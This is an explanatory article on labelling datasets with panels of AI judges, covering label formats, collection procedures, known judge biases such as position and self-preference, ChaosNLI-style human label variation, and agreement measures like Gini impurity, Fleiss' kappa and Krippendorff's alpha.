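# Labelling datasets with several AI judges and interpreting their disagreement

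## What it means to label data with a panel of models

Labelling a dataset means recording an answer for each *item* in it. An item can be a text, a response, or a pair of responses to one prompt, and the answer might be that a comment is toxic, that a summary deserves a 4, or that the second of two replies is better. People used to do nearly all of this work, but researchers now use large language models for much of it. A *judge* is a model that labels or compares texts under written instructions, and a *panel* is a set of judges that label the same items without seeing each other's answers. A *vote* is one judge's answer on one item in one run. The *label* is the final answer in the dataset, after someone has combined the votes. The *codebook* is the set of written definitions and rules for the task.

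*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and includes an example of a judge at work. A user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and wants three examples. Assistant A mostly repeats that the purchases increase the money supply. Assistant B describes effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, reads the question and both replies, then writes a short verdict in favour of B, describing A as repetitive and lacking clear examples and B as relevant and accurate. Most readers would pick B too, but the verdict doesn't mention B's mistake about interest rates. B says they go up when the Fed buys bonds, whereas such purchases normally push them down.

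B's mistake affects each type of label differently. The verdict that B beats A is a *pairwise preference*, and it is probably still right despite the mistake. A *categorical label* puts an item into one of a fixed set of classes. If the codebook's question is whether a reply contains a factual error, the right label for B is "yes", even though B won. A *score* places an item on a scale. For instance, the scoring prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires one integer from 0 to 100 that covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. A judge using that prompt would have to decide how many points to deduct for B's error.

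Comparisons pick up small differences that scores miss, but they get expensive when there are many responses. In early trials for *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that judges that scored responses one at a time often gave similar responses identical scores, so they switched to pairs. They had 65 models answer each prompt, which makes 2,080 possible pairs per prompt. To reduce the cost, they grouped the responses by similarity and kept five, leaving ten pairs. Zheng and colleagues warn that scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes, but some tasks still need them. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge grades one student's solution to a maths problem and has no second solution to compare it with. Teams also convert scores into preferences. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the dataset then records which response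 was preferred and which was rejected.

Labels also differ in how they are used. A *preference dataset* is used to train models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and used 26 million of them to train reward models. These models learn to predict which response people would prefer and then guide the training of other models. Human annotators verified part of the data. For much of the rest, a group of language models voted, each several times, and the team combined the results across models to reduce the bias of any single one.

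An *evaluation dataset* is used to test models. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a system by how often an automatic evaluator finds its responses unsafe. Evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty the benchmark's developers have observed. They tuned the evaluator to miss few unsafe responses, so it flags many safe ones. Part of that error cancels out because the grades are relative to reference systems scored by the same evaluator. A preference dataset has no such correction, so a reward model trained on it will learn any consistent labelling error.

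### From one judge to several

Early results for single judges were good. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that the order of the answers affected the verdicts. When they swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in under 24%. Judges may also favour their own writing. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but the data were too limited to establish self-preference.

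A team can control for order effects by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and counting a win only if both verdicts match. Self-preference is harder to remove because asking the same model again reproduces the same bias, so the natural remedy is to ask a different model.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of that remedy. The team, at the AI company Cohere, built a panel of three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4 alone, then the default choice of judge. Their six datasets covered questions with short factual answers, questions that need several rounds of searching, and hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. For factual questions, each judge voted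 "correct" or "incorrect" and the majority decided the label. For the chatbot prompts, each judge gave a score from 1 to 5 and the team averaged the scores, because three judges often produced no clear majority.

Verga and colleagues measured how well each judge matched human annotators on three of the factual datasets. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

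| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, at between a seventh and an eighth of the price, though the models and prices are now long out of date. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, every member of the panel also beat GPT-4 on its own. The panel's kappa was 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member's on those two datasets, and on HotpotQA it scored below Haiku, one of its members. So a good part of the panel's advantage over GPT-4 comes from GPT-4 grading short answers poorly under that particular prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 drew on outside knowledge when it only had to match an answer to a reference. Telling it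 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

Pooling itself looks better on the chatbot prompts, where the panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking by Chatbot Arena's users, against 0.883 for the best single judges and 0.817 for GPT-4. The table also supports a practical argument for pooling fairly well. The best single judge changes from dataset to dataset, and a team usually doesn't know which one it will be when it starts labelling.

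*Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2024) also found that pooling labels helps. Across five subjective tasks in four languages, the pooled labels of four models were substantially better than those of any one model, although even simple classifiers trained on labelled examples did better still. Panels have since grown, and those in *VoirDire* (2026) have 11 judges for scores and 20 for binary labels and pairwise preferences. However, later work found that judges share many of their errors, so a large panel helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that one nine-judge panel was worth about two independent votes.

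### Two views of disagreement

When several judges label the same items, they will disagree on some of them, and the dataset's builders have to decide what the disagreement means. Builders who used human annotators faced the same question and arrived at two answers.

In the older view, every item has one true label, and annotators disagree because they make mistakes, get tired or misread the instructions. Disagreement is then a sign of poor quality, and the remedy is better training, stricter rules or more votes, since with enough votes the majority should be correct. The rival view is that some items have more than one defensible reading. Collecting more votes on such an item only gives a more precise estimate of how annotators split.

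Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued for the second view using medical texts in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and everybody chose "treats". Another said that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" on this one, which reflected the fact that the sentence suggests a link between antibiotics and typhus without stating one. Aroyo and Welty also reported that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced annotators to make choices they did not believe in. Their general thesis that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics goes well beyond such cases, since the first typhus sentence has a right answer and they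 themselves used disagreement with the crowd to catch careless workers.

The two views make different predictions, which *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested on natural language inference. In this task, an annotator takes one sentence as true and decides whether a second must be true (*entailment*), cannot be true (*contradiction*), or may or may not be true (*neutral*). If the first sentence says that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, then "she is outside" is entailment, "she is in her living room" is contradiction, and "she has brown hair" is neutral.

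Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed each pair of sentences to 50 people, who moved a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true value, perhaps a wide one if the pair is hard. To test this, they fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several to the ratings for each of 496 pairs, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. About 20% of pairs had a substantial second cluster of ratings, but most had just one. So each view is right about some pairs, and the noise view is right about more, at least in this sample.

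Giving people more context, which was meant to reduce disagreement, increased it. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs, though longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase.

Much of the field now uses vocabulary from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She reserves "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention and calls plausible differences "human label variation". She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the two sides cannot both be right. She considers separating error from variation an open problem. Two dissenting labels out of five look the same whether the annotators made mistakes or had good reasons.

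Even if disagreement among human annotators is a sign that an item is ambiguous, disagreement among AI judges may not be. Models can disagree because one of them is weak, and they can agree on an ambiguous item because they learned the same habit from similar data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, think the inference is sound for capable models because, in 14 text-classification tasks from political science, the models tended to disagree on the same texts as the human coders.

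### ChaosNLI and the terms for split labels

Testing whether AI judges disagree on the same items as people requires knowing how people's labels divide on each item, and five annotators per item are too few to show this. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) therefore collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Later studies of AI judges rely heavily on the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI.

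Two of its items show what the extra labels add. In one, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Of the five original annotators for each item, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. When 100 new annotators labelled each item, they split 50 to 50 on the parachute item but chose neutral over entailment by 93 to 7 on the headphones item. The original votes were identical, even though the first item divides people evenly and most of the original annotators got the second one wrong.

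A *hard label* records a single category for an item, here "neutral" for the headphones. A *soft label* records a share or probability for each category: 0.93 neutral, 0.07 entailment, 0 contradiction. The shares of human annotators who chose each category form the *human label distribution*. Preference pairs can also have soft labels; *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of annotators who preferred one response. A panel's vote shares are also a soft label, which may or may not resemble the human one.

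An item is *ambiguous* if more than one label is defensible under the codebook. Ambiguity therefore depends on the item and the codebook. A split vote is evidence of it, but people can disagree about an item that the codebook plainly settles or agree on one that it leaves open.

ChaosNLI has three parts. Two use the three-way task, with 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes SNLI as built from image captions, while MNLI covers a wider range of speech and writing. The third part, αNLI, has 1,532 items. Its annotators read the beginning and end of a short story and pick the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

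Nie and colleagues checked quality with items that had near-unanimous answers. They could not use agreement between workers, since disagreement was what they wanted to measure. Each worker first had to pass a test on five of these items, which about 40% failed for the three-way task. The researchers then mixed more of them at random among the real items and removed workers whose accuracy on them fell below 75%. A separate group of annotators also supplied 100 new labels per item for 200 items from each part. The two groups' label distributions were 0.04 to 0.07 apart on a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1, so the splits are largely reproducible.

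For the SNLI and MNLI parts, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items, but because of this selection, neither figure describes those datasets as a whole. A judge's accuracy will also tend to be lower on these parts than on ordinary data.

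Under the instructions, annotators who felt uncertain had to choose the category they thought best and could not record their doubt. A 50-50 split may therefore come from two groups that each found the answer obvious, or from a hundred people who hesitated and picked one.

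## Writing the task and collecting the votes

Several choices a team makes before its AI judges vote limit what disagreement between the judges can reveal. ChaosNLI had a similar limit because it offered no option for expressing doubt.

### Category, score or comparison

Yes-or-no labels are the easiest to check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 items. Each item paired one written requirement (a *rubric*) with a long research report or with the log of a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs tools on its own. The judge decided whether the output met the requirement. The team chose yes-or-no labels because people can reproduce them, whereas a graded scale has to be designed separately and calibrated more subjectively. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed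 on 90.4% of them. Some of that agreement is probably due to selection, since the team had already removed about 6% of the source requirements as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that demanded the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date.

With only two categories, judges cannot record that an output partly meets a requirement. Peng and colleagues read through the judges' errors and found that they mainly involved either accepting fragmentary evidence as full compliance or adding demands that the requirement did not contain. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) use "yes", "partial" and "no" in MCJudgeBench, a benchmark that tests judges on one constraint at a time. A middle category helps only if the codebook defines where it starts and ends, because it gives judges two boundaries to disagree about instead of one.

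Scores carry more information in principle, but judges use scales differently. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story elements from 1 to 7, and two of them put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent points. A judge's scores can also conflict with its own rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model scored and ranked all eight answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges scored them, but it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

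*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of contradiction between scores and pairwise choices, where the response with the lower score wins the direct comparison. It also describes circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These seem to be rare once a team discards verdicts that change with the order of the responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports them in at most 1.7% of the triples for which all of a judge's verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. For some judges, though, fewer than a fifth of the triples met that condition.

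Categories suit questions about rules and facts, and comparisons suit judging the relative quality of open-ended answers. Scoring an item is worth the trouble mainly when there is no other item to compare it with.

### One rule per call or the whole codebook

Checking an item against 20 requirements can take 20 calls or one. Using six judges and a fifth of their data, Peng and colleagues measured how putting several requirements in one call affects balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met requirements and its accuracy on unmet ones. For research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens (word fragments), putting two to four requirements in one call changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. For coding logs, which averaged 49,400 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call held four or five requirements. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two requirements and 31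 with four, while GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two and 35 with five. The coding subset had only about 170 items, so the individual figures are rough, but the losses are too large and too widespread to be noise.

Long inputs explain part of this. A judge may also read a rule differently when other rules surround it, an effect that Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, call multi-rule inconsistency. They used 500 scenarios, each an exchange between a user and an AI system, and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call, then received the whole ruleset and gave one verdict on it. The possible answers were "yes, violated" (1), "unsure" (½) and "no" (0). If breaking any rule breaks the ruleset, the verdicts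 should satisfy

verdict on the ruleset = max(verdict on rule 1, …, verdict on rule *K*)

and Liao and colleagues counted a scenario as inconsistent when they did not. The six judges were Olmo-3-32B-Think, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With two rules, they were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of scenarios. The rate rose with the size of the ruleset and reached 40–80% with all 57 rules.

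In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI system calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules, including that one.

The judges read individual rules differently when they were given the full set. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and the rate was nearly always lower. Errors in combining the verdicts do not explain the gap, because when the judges had to give a verdict on every rule within the same call, their overall verdict matched those verdicts almost perfectly.

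This doesn't establish that the lenient verdicts are wrong, because the scenarios have no reference labels. Separate calls also create more chances for a false report. With 57 calls per scenario, a judge that wrongly reports a violation in 1% of calls, independently each time, would report at least one false violation in 44% of scenarios. Many of the largest shifts concerned style rules such as "Be creative", which a judge might apply too strictly when checking them alone. Other shifts are more worrying. Liao and colleagues' project page describes a response that urges a tipsy user to take over driving from someone drunker. GPT-OSS-120B flagged the response as possibly encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but classed it as encouraging safe behaviour when it had the full set.

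Judges on a panel can also disagree on an item because they checked different rules. Without instructions to go through the rules one by one, some judges listed nearly all of them, Gemma-4-31B usually checked the ones that looked most suspect, and Muse-Glimmer-30B seemed to pick at random. Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5, so it is not a reliable fix. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency rate from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the ruleset with explicit priorities and exemptions also helped. The two rewritten versions made 18% and 21% of scenarios consistent and about 4% newly inconsistent.

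Labelling is safer when each call asks the judge to apply only one rule, and the prompt includes any other rules it refers to and any rule about priorities. A program then combines the verdicts. A team that can't afford one call per rule can group a few rules in each call and compare the results with single-rule calls on a sample.

### Ties, doubt and written reasons

Offering a tie is meant to spare judges an arbitrary vote between two nearly equal answers. Zarei and colleagues tested this with four judges and 1,200 pairs of summaries of science articles from the *Guardian*. Each judge saw every pair in both orders under two prompt layouts, giving eight combinations of judge and layout. Adding an "Equal" option made outright reversals rarer in seven of the eight. But many verdicts now moved between "Equal" and a preference when the order changed, and the total share of unstable pairs rose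 in six. In one layout, DeepSeek-V3.1 used "Equal" on only one pair, yet its share of unstable pairs rose from 53% to 70%, so the presence of the option changed its other choices.

In a second version of the task, the judges compared the summaries on four qualities separately, and in some runs they first wrote an analysis of each summary. Neither the "Equal" option nor the analysis reliably reduced instability alone, but together they cut it by 44–65% in all eight settings. However, with both, the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons, compared with 37–73% when they wrote the analysis but had no "Equal" option. A preference dataset built this way would therefore lose most of its pairs. Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels either, so the steadier verdicts may or may not be more accurate.

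"Tie", "unclear" and "ambiguous" also mean different things. "Tie" means the two answers are equally good, "unclear" means the judge lacks the information or confidence to decide, and "ambiguous" means the codebook permits more than one label. A team that merges them into one option can't later tell whether the answers were equally good or the instructions were defective. Peng and colleagues told their human annotators to flag ambiguous items instead of guessing, but their AI judges could only answer yes or no. How often even a well-defined option is chosen depends partly on the judge. On the same summaries, the share of "Equal" verdicts ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 26% for GPT-5-mini.

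Asking judges to explain their votes uses more tokens, but the explanations help people trace a disagreement to a particular phrase in the codebook. Judges should write the explanation before voting, because one written afterwards cannot have influenced the vote. Even then, a plausible explanation does not prove what produced the vote.

### The collection procedure

With the form settled, collection follows six steps:

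1. Give every judge the same codebook, word for word, in the version that came out of the pilot.
2. Start a new context for each vote, so that no judge sees another's answers or its own earlier ones.
3. Remove the names of authors and models from the items.
4. Collect votes on pairs in both orders.
5. Run each judge several times.
6. Decide in advance what happens to an answer that the program cannot read.

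Giving every judge the same prompt makes their disagreement easier to interpret. If the prompts differ, the judges are answering different questions, and a split between them could come from the prompts. The drawback is that tuning the wording for each judge might improve the votes, since different judges do best with different prompts. In tests on coding logs by Peng and colleagues, a stricter prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

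A clinical jury shows the second and third steps in practice. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with doctors on real cases from a South African public hospital. Specialists supplied reference diagnoses for 300 cases, but they could not score all the models' answers, which required more than 10,000 evaluations, so a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored them. Each juror worked alone and saw only a model's answer and the reference, without the model's name or the patient's record. It scored the diagnosis, the list of alternative diagnoses, the reasoning and patient safety from 1 to 5 and gave reasons for its scores. The team then averaged the three jurors' scores.

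The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists. Its diagnosis scores correlated with theirs at 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel, which rescored only 30 cases. The blinding also had a drawback, because jurors without the patient's record could not notice when the reference was wrong. This was a real possibility, since senior doctors who reviewed 20 cases of extreme disagreement found evidence that the models' combined diagnoses were better than the specialists'.

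### Hidden names and self-preference

Hiding names guards against judges favouring selections labelled as their own. Chae and colleagues showed judges the same items with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, regardless of who had made the selection, and the average gap ranged from 0.29 to 0.57 points across the four seven-point scales.

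However, hiding names does little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank that answer got from the other seven judges, which holds the answer's quality constant. With names hidden, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, out of a maximum possible difference of seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 200 questions where the judges ranked the answers both ways, the bias was 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

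Judges may therefore respond to the style of an answer or to the evidence it uses. Another result from Chae and colleagues fits this explanation. Their items were selections from a fixed list of sentences, so they contained none of the judges' own prose. With names hidden, self-preference disappeared once the analysis excluded two judges that barely distinguished between items. However, familiar wording may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some self-preference remained, most clearly on coding tasks, even among the outputs that were most predictable to the judges.

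In the study by Bassett and colleagues, all three jurors were among the ten models under test, but the jury showed no systematic preference for its members' own diagnoses. This may be because the jurors had a reference answer to compare the diagnoses with. Where no reference exists, a judge should not vote on its own model's outputs. It may still favour outputs from other models in its family, a preference that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures with judges that never score their own outputs.

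### Position bias and the order of answers

Position bias remains large. Under forced choice, the four judges in Zarei and colleagues' study changed their preferred summary on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge chose the same position both times.

| Judge | Article first: chose 1st / 2nd position twice | Summaries first: chose 1st / 2nd position twice |
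|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. The direction of the bias thus depends on the layout as well as the judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the second position in 83% of the cases where order affected its verdict. Because the bias is unstable, a team can't measure it once and subtract it from later votes.

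These judges are not the newest, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges, reports less bias in frontier and reasoning models. It measures bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer, which ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge can score low on this measure and still reverse many of its verdicts. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b would score about 0.005 because its two tendencies in the table almost cancel, yet its verdict reversed on nearly a quarter of the pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, checks each verdict after a swap. Its eight judges had an average error of 31.4%, and the best had 24.4%.

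Neither swapping nor hiding names affects a preference that all judges share, such as one for length. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of decided pairs, and 57% after they made the summaries nearly equal in length. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can be more complete.

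### Run-to-run noise and unreadable answers

A judge can also change its vote when the prompt stays the same. Many teams try to prevent this by fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each with these settings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on 0.13% of verdicts. The figure was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 across the study's benchmarks. Gemini's flips were concentrated in a minority of items, on which two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The flips averaged out, so Gemini's ranking of models hardly changed, but in a dataset each flip changes an item's label.

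Repeated runs reduce this noise. If a judge is right with probability *p* on an item, and its runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.8 rises to about 0.90, but 0.4 falls to 0.35, so voting reinforces the answer the judge gives most often, even when it is wrong. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the gain came within three to five votes. Accuracy on coding logs rose by up to 4.3 points with five votes, but GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. It gave the wrong answer more often than not on about a fifth of the requirements, and extra votes made the majority more likely to be wrong on those. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, likewise concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

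This instability can be hard to see in a judge's overall accuracy, which may vary little between runs. When Peng and colleagues repeated whole runs on the coding logs, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.25 to 1.08 points, depending on the judge. That figure is useful for ranking judges, but it doesn't show which items would get different labels if the run were repeated.

Five judges, two orders and three runs make 30 calls per pair. Running each order once and repeating only the pairs on which votes differ takes fewer calls, but it misses an inconsistent judge whose votes happen to match in both orders.

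Some calls produce no usable vote. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text answers were unreadable, mostly because the judge repeated itself until it reached the length limit without giving a verdict. An unusually small reasoning budget probably contributed. Requiring fixed output fields, with the explanation before the verdict, brought the failures close to zero.

For the failures that remain, Peng and colleagues assigned a random label and counted it. That is a fair penalty when the aim is to test judges, but in a labelling project it would add disagreement that didn't come from the judges. It is better to retry a fixed number of times and then record the vote as missing. Bassett and colleagues did this with the models that produced the diagnoses, allowing up to five attempts. In their study, Claude models answered only about 65% of cases, mainly because of a limit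 of 100 images, so the missing answers were concentrated among patients with many scans. If a panel of judges had the same problem, it would be missing some of its judges on those items.

### Separate votes or discussion

A team could instead let the judges read each other's answers and argue until they agree. A judge that had missed a line in a long log could then learn of it from another. In a majority vote, two judges that overlooked the decisive evidence would outvote the one that found it. Discussion could correct some errors, since three of the strongest judges tested by Peng and colleagues made largely different mistakes, with an overlap of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs.

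After judges discuss an item, however, their votes are no longer good evidence of whether it is ambiguous. If the vote is unanimous, the judges may have agreed from the start, one of them may have pointed out a fact, or the others may have given in to a confident argument. Someone looking for ambiguous items needs to tell these cases apart, but the final votes are the same in all of them. High agreement after discussion also doesn't show that the codebook is clear.

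The two human specialists who worked with Bassett and colleagues reviewed each case alone, then met and settled on one diagnosis. This is a sensible way to produce a reference answer, but the agreed diagnosis doesn't show whether they differed at first. Peng and colleagues had their two groups of experts label everything separately, calculated the agreement, and only then resolved the differences by going back to the evidence. A panel of models can work in the same order, discussing only the items on which their separate votes split. The outcome of the discussion can then be stored beside those votes.

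## Measuring agreement on each item and across the dataset

Once the judges have voted separately, the results form a grid with a row for each item and a column for each judge. A team can measure disagreement within a row to find contested items, or agreement over the whole grid to see how consistently the judges applied the codebook. Either way, each judge should have one vote per item, so a team that ran a judge three times should first reduce those runs to a single vote. Runs of the same model tend to agree with each other and would inflate the measured agreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures this self-agreement separately, treating a judge's runs as if they came from different raters.

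### Disagreement on one item

Suppose that *n* judges vote on an item and *n*(c) of them choose label c. The *vote share* of that label is *p*(c) = *n*(c) / *n*. Two common measures turn the shares into a single number, adding up over all the labels:

entropy = −Σ *p*(c) log₂ *p*(c)

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ *p*(c)²

Gini impurity and entropy are both 0 for a unanimous vote and highest when all labels get equal shares of the votes. With two labels, Gini impurity simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of either label. A 4–1 split therefore has a Gini impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and an entropy of −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits.

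| Split among five judges | Larger vote share | Gini impurity | Entropy (bits) | Pairs of judges that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 4 of 10 |

An item's Gini impurity is the probability that two votes drawn at random with replacement differ. Drawing without replacement gives the share of judge pairs that disagree, which equals the Gini impurity times *n*/(*n* − 1) for *n* judges. For a 4–1 split, this share is 0.40. It is better than Gini impurity for comparing panels of different sizes.

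With two labels, all these measures rank items in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. With three or more, the order can change. If ten judges split 5–5 on one item and 7–2–1 on another, Gini impurity is higher for the 5–5 split (0.50 against 0.46), but entropy is higher for the 7–2–1 split (1.16 against 1.00) because it gives more weight to rare votes. For ordered scores, the standard deviation works better than either measure, because both count a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5.

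With five judges and two labels, the votes on an item can split only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), and one stray vote is enough to move an item from 5–0 to 4–1. The measures can therefore sort items into rough groups for inspection, but they can't rank them finely.

### Agreement across the dataset

Suppose that five judges each decide whether response A or response B is better in eight pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
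|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of judge pairs that agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

*Raw agreement* is the average of the bottom row, 6.0 / 8 = 0.75. Two judges picked at random gave the same answer three times out of four.

Some of those matches would occur even if the judges ignored the responses. A received 28 of the 40 votes, or 70%. Two votes drawn at random from the whole pool would both be A with probability 0.7² and both be B with probability 0.3², so they would match with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Kappa measures how far the panel got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

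κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.40

*Fleiss' kappa* estimates chance agreement from the pooled votes of all judges. *Cohen's kappa* is for exactly two judges and keeps their label frequencies separate. For each label, it multiplies the share of items to which one judge gave that label by the other judge's share, then adds up the products to estimate chance agreement. As a result, Cohen's kappa can be higher for judges that lean in different directions, even at the same rate of agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares cases in which two raters agree on 60% of items. Kappa is 0.13 when one says "yes" to 60% of the items and the other to 70%, but 0.26 when the second rater says "yes" to only 30%.

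*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement in the example is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn without replacement from the pool of 40 differ, 2 × 28 × 12 / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.43, so alpha is about 0.42. Alpha is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because its expected disagreement excludes pairing a vote with itself, and the gap shrinks as the number of votes grows.

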